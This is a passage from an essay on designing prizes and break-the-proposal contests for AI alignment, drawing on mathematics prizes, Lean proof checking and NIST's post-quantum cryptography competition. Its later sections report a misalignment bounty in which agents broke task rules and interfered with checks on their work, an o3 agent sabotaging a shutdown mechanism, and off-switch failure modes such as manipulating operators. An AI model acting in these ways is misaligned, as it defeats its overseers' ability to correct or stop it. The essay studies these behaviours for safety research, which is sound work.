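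The cards worked because a single mistake can invalidate a proof, and a student can often find it without knowing how to prove the theorem. Judging an alignment proposal is rarely as easy. In the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), judges had to describe a whole imaginary world in which a proposal would fail.

Serious mathematicians showed little interest in the prize. Amateurs kept sending proofs even after hyperinflation had wiped out most of its value, so many of them must have wanted the fame more than the money. The academy's rules required a proof to be published and then left open to comment from other mathematicians for two years, but people still mailed manuscripts to Göttingen. The academy offered nothing for showing that the theorem was false.

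Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997, when it was worth about 75,000 Deutschmarks. According to du Sautoy (2003), in *The Music of the Primes*, the story of the prize had brought the theorem to Wiles's attention when he was ten. If so, Wolfskehl's money did help, by interesting a child who proved the theorem about thirty years later. Wiles also depended on work that other mathematicians had done for their own reasons, especially Ken Ribet's 1986 proof that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves.

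### What Erdős's prices meant

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, offered prizes for hundreds of problems, mostly his own. Many of the prizes were $100 or less. He paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for proving that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers has evenly spaced sequences of every length. He offered $10,000 for a result on large gaps between prime numbers.

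These sums were poor pay. A $1,000 prize for a year of full-time work comes to about 50 cents an hour, and Erdős joked that his prizes broke the minimum-wage law. But other mathematicians could tell from the size of a prize how hard an expert thought the problem was, and solving one with a large prize was an honour. After Erdős died, his friend Ronald Graham kept paying the prizes, and winners could get a cheque with Erdős's signature to frame rather than cash.

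Erdős could also use the size of a prize to show what he believed. He said one conjecture about gaps between primes was certainly true, and offered $100 for a proof and $25,000 for a disproof. The organiser of an alignment prize could similarly offer a large sum for breaking a claim that everyone relies on, and the expected cost would be small if the claim is sound.

The prizes probably affected which problems people tried more than how hard they worked. James Maynard, working alone, and a team of four independently solved the $10,000 problem within days of each other in August 2014, which suggests that new methods had made it solvable. Money mattered even less to Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture and in 2010 turned down a million dollars for it. People in the Polymath projects, which work on mathematical problems openly online, have taken part without any prize.

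Alignment funders can't easily set prize amounts the way Erdős did. His amounts were informative because he had spent a lifetime on such problems and other people could see how often he was right. Nobody yet has the track record to judge whether an alignment problem is worth $100 or $10,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to suspect that one of its own matrix completion problems had no solution in the form it wanted.

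### The Clay rules

Perelman refused a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers that sum for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its rules avoid Landau's difficulty by leaving most of the checking to others. Under the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), the institute does not accept direct submissions and does not promise an explanation to anyone whose solution it turns down.

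A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute judges acceptance from signs such as papers and conferences that discuss the work and awards that recognize it. Once these conditions are met, the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts, to examine the solution in detail.

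The waiting period is well justified. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and by September mathematicians had found a serious error. He took another year to repair it.

Relying on general acceptance can also mean rejecting a proof that is essentially correct. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a private scholar who specialised in radio engineering, published a solution to a famous problem of Gauss's. Experts rejected it, mainly because he had quoted a passage they knew was wrong from an older book, although his proof never used it. They recognised that he had been essentially right only after Harold Stark published a proof in 1967, two years after Heegner's death. An organiser who hopes to hear from outsiders should worry about this kind of mistake as well as about wrong proofs.

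Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, an answer in either direction can win for P versus NP and Navier–Stokes. For the other problems, a counterexample can earn the full prize if it effectively settles the problem. If the problem can be saved by rewording it or excluding a special case, the institute may instead pay the finder a small award from other funds, and the million dollars remains available for the revised problem.

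Even in mathematics, people can disagree for years about whether a counterexample works. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample to a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1991. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, and Voevodsky wasn't convinced that it did until 2013. By then, worries about undetected errors had led Voevodsky to work on checking proofs by computer.

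### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof against the basic rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. The user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem.

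For example, someone might want to prove that the square of an even number is even. An even number is $2k$ for some whole number $k$, and

$$(2k)^2=4k^2=2(2k^2).$$

The kernel checks that the rules of arithmetic allow each equality, that $2k^2$ is a whole number, and that the result fits the definition of "even". The check does not depend on who found the proof or how confident they are.

Checking proofs this way used to take a lot of work. When Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres in 1998, a panel of referees spent years on it and ended up 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal version took about 20 work-years. AI systems can now translate many written proofs into Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem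 that took an AI 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

The kernel can have bugs, and developers found one in Lean in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. A more common difficulty is that the formal statement may not say what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's theorem:

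$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N},\quad n\ge 3\;\Rightarrow\;a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

In Lean, $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero, so the statement is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited $n$ to multiples of 4, Lean would accept Fermat's proof of that case without any sign that most of the theorem was missing.

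Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, whose author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove.

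### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

These difficulties mattered in late October 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces between particles, but nobody had shown that such a theory was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with a version in Lean. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

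Five experts agreed to examine the claimed proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In early November they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They reported the outcome on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

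OpenAI first offered a formal theorem that was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

A theorem like this could be too weak. Earlier in the year, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had used Lean to prove that a much simpler theory, with particles that never interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore already be true, without establishing anything about Yang–Mills theory. The formal statement needs further conditions that identify the right theory, and someone who knows the physics has to choose them.

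The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction rests on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the main idea. Assigning credit requires someone who knows the literature. In this case, five eminent specialists took about a month to check the statement and the credit for one result.

### Could an AI proof win a Millennium Prize?

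OpenAI's Yang–Mills result does not qualify for the Clay prize, mainly because it covers only half of the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers only complete solutions, and its official problem description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* by Jaffe and Witten, also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, comes closer. In TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the company says it used roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find a smooth flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force. But a proof can win only two years after it appears in an approved outlet, so even one published in a journal on 5 December 2026 could not win before December 2028. OpenAI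 does not intend to seek the prize.

A proof posted online instead of in a journal can still eventually qualify for a prize. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture only online, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered him the prize money after other mathematicians had written out and checked the details.

The rules date from 2018 and don't mention AI. They let the institute give a prize to one person or divide it among several solvers, so it would have to decide who had solved the problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together. The institute has at least prepared for disputes like the one over Yang–Mills. It pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and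 it may give part of the award to the people who had them.

### Seven hundred papers and too few readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release them, and set up procedures for revising and citing them. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, on subjects from faster matrix multiplication to graph colouring. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

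OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One proof had used +1 where the paper's conventions required −1, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had a Lean version. Roughly 400 manuscripts, about 55 per cent of the collection, had no Lean code, so the withdrawals are less than 1 per cent of that group. This figure covers only manuscripts in which someone had found an error, and few people can have read many of the papers.

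The Lean code also needs careful reading. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a prize judge who saw working Lean code with an entry could easily assume that it proved the main result.

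On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI's rapid rise in their field. The total includes AI tools and computing as well as money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers will apply with proposals, and that the foundation will support workshops and conferences on assessing AI-assisted results and setting standards for reviewing them. The programme therefore awards grants rather than paying a fee for each paper.

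A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's own $5 million comes to about $7,000 per manuscript, perhaps a week of an expert consultant's time. The full $15 million would be about $40,000 for each group of results. Either sum might pay for a careful reading of a typical paper, but neither would come close to covering the Yang–Mills committee's work. The money also has to cover workshops, and AI companies will presumably release more papers before anyone has finished checking these.

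### Which lessons carry over to alignment

An alignment organiser could easily adopt the waiting period, for example by paying half of a prize at once and the rest two years later if nobody has found a counterexample. But the delay only helps if people keep looking for flaws in the winning proposal. A proposed solution to a Millennium problem attracts experts from all over the world, while an alignment proposal may go two years without a counterexample only because nobody has looked for one, so the organiser would have to use part of the money to pay people to look.

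Clay's small award for a counterexample that leads to a better problem also suits theoretical alignment, where most of the progress often comes from rewording the problem. Clay's rule on earlier work suits the field too. Under a similar rule, the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards could have recognised Yoav Shoham's earlier papers without diminishing de Font-Reaulx's prize.

Refusing direct submissions would make less sense for an alignment prize. Clay can refuse them because thousands of mathematicians and dozens of journals will examine a serious solution for free. Theoretical alignment has few journals and qualified reviewers, and its contests are usually meant to find people who aren't yet known.

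General acceptance is an even worse fit, because alignment researchers often disagree about results whose mathematics is correct. For instance, even if Lean verified every line of Thornley's proofs about the shutdown problem, Thorstad would still object that the theorems leave out something important.

A formal statement of the goal would help, but there would always be a risk that it was too weak. Suppose a contest asked for an agent that provably never stops anyone from pressing its off-switch. An agent that does nothing would satisfy this condition, as would one that talks its operators out of ever wanting to press the switch, or one that builds a second machine to guard the switch. Each added condition would exclude one of these cases, but nobody knows when the list of conditions is complete.

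Physicists had worked with Yang–Mills theory since 1954 and knew many things a correct version had to do, so the committee for that problem could turn some of that knowledge into tests. Alignment researchers have no such shared knowledge about honesty or corrigibility. Even ARC's conjecture about estimating averages, which was exact enough for an AI to refute, was only a stand-in for what ARC wanted.

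A contest could instead reward good formal statements and test each one on cases where the right answer is obvious. For example, under a definition of an honest reporter for ELK, the direct translator would have to count as honest, and the definition would have to exclude the human simulator, including its more thorough versions. Judges might agree on a dozen such cases long before they agreed on a definition. They would still need people to search for other reporters that satisfy a proposed definition but are plainly dishonest.

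## Paying people to break proposals

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a practical encryption scheme is secure, because the proof would have to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of. At best they prove that breaking the scheme is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and hope that the problem is hard. So they publish the design, invite people to attack it, and trust it more as the attacks fail.

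How much more they should trust it depends on who has tried. Suppose there is an even chance that a design has a flaw, and that each of ten teams has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw if one exists. All ten would miss it with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. If all ten fail, the chance that the design is flawed drops from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.35}{0.5\times0.35+0.5}\approx 26\%.$$

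If all ten teams use the same method and succeed or fail together, their failure is no stronger evidence than one team's, and the chance drops only to 47 per cent.

### From 69 schemes to five

The largest recent test of this approach began in December 2016, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public-key schemes that could resist attacks by quantum computers. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key without sharing a secret beforehand, or lets one computer sign a message so that others can check where it came from. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key schemes in common use.

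Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that each team that entered had to summarise the known attacks on its own scheme and estimate how much computing they would take. It also had to say which of five security levels each version of the scheme reached. NIST encouraged proofs of security but didn't require them.

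NIST defined exactly what the schemes for agreeing on keys should achieve. Roughly, an attacker sees an encrypted key and is then shown either the real key or a random one. The attacker may ask the owner to decrypt anything else, and wins by telling the two apart noticeably more often than chance. At the lowest level of security, an attack counts as a break if it wins with less computing than it takes to find a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher, by trying the possibilities. NIST estimated that this search takes $2^{143}$ basic logic operations on an ordinary computer.

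People could still argue about borderline cases. The Kyber team, whose scheme NIST later chose, estimated that the best attack on its smallest version took $2^{151}$ operations, but said the figure could be wrong by a factor of up to $2^{16}$ in either direction. The attack could therefore take anywhere from $2^{135}$ to $2^{167}$ operations, a range that includes the limit.

NIST published the entries, collected public comments and held conferences where teams and attackers presented their work. After each round it shortened the list and published a report. Teams could fix small problems between rounds, and some merged their schemes.

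| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15, including seven finalists |
| July 2022 | First selections | Four chosen, four kept for more study |
| March 2025 | Fourth-round selection | One more chosen |

In August 2024 NIST published standards based on three of the first four winners. The fifth winner, HQC, is used to establish shared keys, as Kyber is, but relies on different mathematics, so one breakthrough is less likely to break both. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reported that NIST planned a draft HQC standard for early 2026 and a final one for 2027. In 2026 NIST was still evaluating additional signature schemes.

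### Rainbow and SIKE

Two schemes advanced far in this process before attackers broke them in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the seven finalists. Its public key is a list of quadratic polynomials, and its secret key includes a set of inputs for which every polynomial equals zero.

Ward Beullens of IBM Research found that a random guess produces a set of much simpler equations, and that about one time in 15 some hidden input satisfies them. In the smallest second-round version of Rainbow, these equations reduce the number of unknowns from 96 to 31, few enough for a laptop to handle. According to Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, each guess takes 3 hours and 32 minutes to test, so the average attack takes

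$$15.06\times3.53\approx53\text{ hours}.$$

That is about $2^{61}$ operations, when the scheme was supposed to require at least $2^{143}$. The Rainbow team had already made the scheme slightly larger for the third round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new version would take 256 times as much work. That would take about a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still far too short for a scheme meant to protect signatures for decades.

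Beullens had published a weaker attack earlier in the third round. He estimated that it took about $2^{127}$ operations against the smallest version of the finalist, Rainbow, but the Rainbow team argued that the scheme still met NIST's requirements. That argument no longer held once the later attack recovered a secret key on a laptop. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* confirms that the break kept Rainbow from being selected.

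Rainbow had gone unbroken for 17 years, but people hadn't been trying hard to break it for all of that time. Beullens writes that research on breaking it seemed to have settled down after 2008, until its entry in NIST's competition prompted more. The years when few people were trying added little evidence that it was secure.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, came from a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Its secret is a route through an enormous network of mathematical curves. Each side also publishes some extra points that let both sides arrive at the same key. Costello, a member of the SIKE team, defended the scheme in *The Case for SIKE* (2021), describing the underlying problem as "a decade unscathed". He pointed out that RSA and other famous systems had lost some of their claimed security in their first ten years, while SIKE's team had shrunk its keys because the known attacks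 turned out to be harder to carry out than expected.

Some researchers had worried about the extra points because they were enough to break lopsided versions of the system. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had written a paper on their failed attempts to extend such attacks to the real system, and Costello counted their failure in SIKE's favour. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points to recover its secret keys, and Martindale was among those who independently found a similar attack. A later version of the attack took 11 seconds to break the largest proposed keys, which were supposed to require about $2^{256}$ operations. NIST's competition page carries a notice from SIKE's own team that nobody should use the scheme.

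### The cash challenge

SIKE's supporters had offered money for a break. Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) promised $5,000 and $50,000 for solving two small versions of the problem. Anyone with a possible solution could check it against a published fingerprint of the right answer. Winners had to describe their method and the computing resources they used.

Costello explains that the team chose the sizes so that someone with a real breakthrough could solve both easily, while someone without one would need a large but feasible amount of computing. A standard attack on a problem with a number $p$ takes about $p^{1/4}$ steps. In the $50,000 version, $p$ was 217 bits long, half its length in the smallest real version, so the attack would take about $2^{54}$ steps instead of $2^{108}$.

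Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto won the $5,000 in August 2021 with an improved version of a known search method. This didn't threaten SIKE, because its team had assumed that such searches were possible at that size. Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 on 22 July 2022 with their new attack, which did threaten SIKE. Without a description of each method, an observer would have seen two correct answers and couldn't have told which one exposed a weakness in SIKE.

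The money may have encouraged people to look, but it probably didn't bring the break forward by much, since others found a similar attack at about the same time. The $55,000 was still a bargain for anyone planning to use SIKE, because an organisation that had spent years installing it around the world would have lost far more.

The RSA Factoring Challenge had a different purpose. It helped show how large a number the good methods already known could factor as computers improved. From 1991 to 2007, RSA Laboratories offered money to people who could split certain large numbers into their two prime factors. Everyone knew that this would break an RSA key of the same size.

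When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman proposed RSA in 1978, they suggested that numbers of about 200 digits would leave a margin of safety. In 2009 a team factored a 232-digit number from the challenge's list, too late for its $50,000 prize. RSA's users could respond by choosing longer keys, but SIKE's users couldn't usefully do that because the new attack's running time grew so slowly with key length.

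An alignment organiser could run either kind of challenge. Measuring how many attempts it takes to make a particular model misbehave would be like the RSA challenge, and looking for a case that defeats the whole training method would be more like the SIKE challenge. A small prize that goes unclaimed for a year is much weaker evidence of robustness in the second kind of challenge, because the attack may require an idea that nobody has had yet.

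### When a competition makes security worse

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who entered several such competitions and organised one himself, doubts that they reduce risk as much as people assume. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of NIST's 69 original entries had been broken by November 2023. He called a scheme broken if somebody had shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, and he counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

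| Group | Schemes | Known broken |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 |
| Entries unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 |
| Entries NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 |

A quarter of the schemes that survived about a year of public attack later failed. More generally, if people break a fraction $p$ of schemes within the review period and a fraction $q$ eventually, the chance that a survivor is breakable is

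$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

For NIST's first round, $p$ was $21/69$ and $q$ was at least $33/69$, which gives at least 25 per cent. Nobody knows the final value of $q$, so any competition that ends on a fixed date may choose a scheme that someone breaks the following year.

The schemes NIST chose also did worse than the ones it rejected. Of the 48 schemes still unbroken after the first round, NIST kept 28, and 10 of those were later broken, compared with two of the 20 it rejected. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have cared more about speed than it admitted, and that faster schemes may be weaker. He also considers whether attackers concentrated on the schemes NIST chose, in which case the rejected ones would look safer only because fewer people were trying to break them.

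The difference is also smaller than it looks, because four of the failures were closely related schemes broken using the same advance. Counting those four as one reduces the failure rate from 10 in 28 to 7 in 25. None of the five schemes NIST eventually chose was among the failures, which matters more to its users.

Judging entries on speed has discouraged cautious designs before. When NIST chose AES in 2000, it judged that a rival called Serpent had a high security margin and the winner an adequate one, and it criticized Serpent only for its performance. Bernstein took this as a warning and made his own cipher less cautious than he might have, because he feared that judges would dismiss it as slow. Designers who expect to be judged this way will offer smaller margins, and users will have fewer safe schemes to choose from.

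A competition also creates much of its attackers' work. Few people can break ciphers, and they have to divide their time among many designs that would not exist without the contest. Academics also have a reason not to be too cautious in their designs, because a scheme that fails in an interesting way leads to more papers than one that simply works.

An organiser may even want a weak winner. In the 1970s the US government held a competition to choose a standard cipher, which became known as DES. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency, its staff discussed making the cipher strong enough to stop most attackers but weak enough for the agency to break. The agency tried to persuade IBM, which designed DES, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Trying every 56-bit key takes only $1/256$ of the work of trying every 64-bit key. An AI company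 that ran a contest to test its own safety method would have a milder conflict of interest, since it might prefer attacks that exposed easily fixed flaws.

Even so, Bernstein can think of many more failures among ciphers chosen without a competition. Narrowing a competition's list from 69 schemes to 15 leaves attackers more time for each, and entering Rainbow in a competition led people to attack it again. In his own competition, Bernstein made entrants explain how somebody could have hidden a weakness in their design. The organizers of an alignment contest could ask each entrant how a developer might follow the proposal exactly and still produce a deceptive model.

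The strongest parts of his argument are about incentives, which an organiser can change. An organiser who rewards speed or novelty will tend to get fast or novel designs, some of which will be unsafe. Alignment contests haven't usually scored proposals by cost, but ELK entrants had to keep the extra cost of training low, so they faced some of the same pressure.

### Attackers who hadn't tried yet

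On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't identify the systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

Those systems already had the weaknesses before anyone discovered them, despite all the attacks they had survived. Their record was good evidence that the methods already tried couldn't break them, but little evidence that better methods would fail too. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, and according to the announcement, the weaknesses don't affect them. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

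A proposal that survives public attacks may still have been broken by someone who kept quiet. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, exploited a weakness in MD5, a method for producing short fingerprints of files. Researchers had publicly broken MD5 in 2004, but Flame used a variant of the attack that none of them had seen.

A safety method for advanced AI faces a similar problem, because its most capable attacker may be the AI it is supposed to control. If human reviewers spend a year trying and failing to break a proposal, that is some evidence that people can't break it, but a model that understands the situation better than the reviewers might break it quickly. Organisers should therefore let strong models attack proposals too, and repeat the test when better models appear.

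AI has already changed this kind of testing in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported in July 2026 that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, one of the additional signature schemes NIST was considering. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the research took the model about 60 hours. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so this was a good time to find the problem.

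The attack was also easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see that it recovers keys and signs messages. The model's other result, a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, was harder to verify because nobody could run it to the end. Even with a machine-checked proof, experts would still have to check the theorem's statement. An organiser who expects hundreds of AI-written attacks should design the contest so that most come with something a computer can run.

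### A bounty for misbehaving agents

In 2025 Palisade Research tried something similar for AI, asking people for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users hadn't intended. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that the contest ran from 5 August to 9 September and received 295 submissions. Nine won prizes of $250 to $1,000, totaling $3,750.

Entrants supplied a task for an AI agent, a description and a sealed computing environment in which the organisers could repeat the test. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment. A language model then screened the records for genuine misalignment, and people reviewed the examples and chose the winners. In several winning examples, the agent broke the rules of its task or interfered with a check on its work.

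Five of the eight criteria concerned the behaviour itself, which had to be within the abilities of current or near-future AI, possible in the situation described, harmful or unethical, new, and spontaneous enough that the entrant hadn't simply told the agent to misbehave. The other three concerned the audience. An example should be worth sharing widely, pose a threat that non-experts could grasp, and take only two or three sentences to explain.

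This made sense for a contest meant to raise public awareness of AI risks, but it would be a poor way to find the most serious flaws. The attack on Rainbow would have done badly on the last three criteria. A subtle failure in an AI's training could be just as hard to explain, and a contest for researchers should still reward whoever finds it.

Running each submission again was a good safeguard because it excluded stories that nobody could reproduce. But one run would be a poor test of rare behaviour. Turtayev and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite being told to allow the shutdown. A judge who ran that test once would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A single run can also make an unusual accident look typical. If an agent misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs, about three of the 295 submissions would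 succeed by chance.

The organisers could have reduced both errors by running promising submissions many times and reporting how often the agent misbehaved. They acknowledge that they didn't test changes to the wording of the tasks either. Entrants could keep revising a task until the agent misbehaved, so the winning examples show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The organisers released all the submissions so that others could investigate this.

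The bounty also had no proposal to break, because nobody had claimed that an agent based on o3 would never do these things. If a developer had published a specific promise about the agent's behaviour, one reproducible counterexample could have refuted it.

### What an alignment contest would need

First, the proposal must stay fixed while people try to break it. ELK's builder could keep changing a proposal in reply to the breaker. This helps to develop an idea but makes survival hard to interpret, because the surviving version may be one that nobody has seriously attacked. An organiser could copy NIST by freezing each proposal for a round, publishing every successful attack, and allowing repairs only before the next round. A repaired proposal would then have to be tested again before people trusted it.

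Attackers also need a reason to take part. Beullens got a best-paper award for breaking Rainbow, and a young cryptographer can build a career on such results. Someone who refutes an alignment proposal may get only a few approving comments on a forum. ARC paid for new counterexamples, but most of its ELK awards went to people making proposals. An organiser could set aside half the prize money for breaks and pay the largest sums for breaking the proposals that other people rely on most.

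It would also be worth paying something for careful accounts of failed attacks, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a proposal has survived a hundred serious attempts or none. Martindale and Panny's paper on SIKE gave such an account for one type of attack and described the problem for people who might try again.

A five-week bounty like Palisade's can find mistakes that are easy to spot, but other flaws can take years to find. SIKE was broken after 11 years and Rainbow after 17. The organiser of an alignment prize can't wait that long to assess a method that developers want to use next year. As a compromise, the organiser could announce the first results after a few months and keep paying for breaks as long as anyone uses the method.

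The hardest requirement to meet is a definition of a break. NIST could name a property, set the minimum amount of computation that violating it should take, and check many of the attacks by computer. Alignment has no agreed equivalent for honesty or corrigibility, and an attacker can't prove that a counterexample works by running it on a laptop if it involves a kind of AI that nobody has built.

An organiser could still define a break for a narrower claim. Suppose a team says that its training method makes a model report thefts honestly in a simulated vault. The simulator records where the diamond is, so the organiser could pay anyone who finds a situation in which the model correctly predicts the sensor readings after a theft but reports in at least 90 of 100 runs that the diamond is safe. Judges would have little room to disagree about whether a situation qualifies, and an AI could search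 for such situations continuously.

A break in this small vault would be strong evidence against the method, but survival would be much weaker evidence for it. SIKE's team had a formula for how much harder a known attack would become as the keys got longer, but the team was still wrong about the scheme's security because a new attack didn't follow that formula. Alignment researchers lack even a rough formula for how much harder it is to keep a model honest when it understands things nobody can check.

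## Publishing proposals before they are finished

NIST asked for complete encryption schemes, but alignment researchers often publish proposals when they have an idea, some known gaps and no proof. Many post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a companion site that opened in 2018. Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, but its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment.

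### Drafts in public

Authors often begin with an "epistemic status", a line or two about how confident they are and how much work they have done. For instance, an author might write that they are fairly sure the problem is real, doubt their solution and spent only one afternoon on it. Readers then know which part to criticize, and the author can publish a weak idea without pretending it is strong.

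Readers may comment within hours, and the author can reply, correct the post or write a sequel. LessWrong also holds a yearly review of older posts, which some authors use to explain what they would now change.

Publishing an unfinished proposal works badly when nobody responds, because the author can't tell whether readers agreed, got lost or never opened it. Old links also cause problems by leading people to the first version of an idea after its author has abandoned it.

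### How the debate proposal changed

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a method in which two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards the copy that convinces the judge. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the judge can supervise models that know more than the judge does.

In February 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, both at OpenAI, posted a progress report on the Alignment Forum. They had asked people to play the debaters and found that the dishonest side could win by staying vague and changing its meaning later. To fix this, they let each debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy couldn't know how the argument had developed since then, so it couldn't adjust its answers to fit.

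Ten months later they posted a problem that this repair didn't solve. Suppose a model supports a false conclusion with a chain of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Its opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong. If the opponent challenges a step at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error, so the judge will usually see it fail to refute a sound step. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. They had no general solution, but they described the failure precisely enough for other people to work on it.

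In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a revised version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each step is to be true, but doesn't have to find the bad one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Those estimates are fair, so the prover gains nothing by challenging them, and together they allow for one error.

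The new method needs an extra assumption. An honest prover must have an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates. The 100-step chain doesn't qualify. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$100\times0.01=1,$$

so the conclusion is certainly false even though every step looks almost certain. Nobody has shown that the true claims people care about always have sturdier arguments. The 2025 version is therefore still a partial proposal, but its gap is much narrower than the one in 2018.

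It is hard to know how much the public posts sped this up. Irving helped invent debate and could have learned of the problem privately. The posts were more useful to people like Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who had no part in the original proposal and could read exactly where it failed.

### Polymath and the gaps between primes

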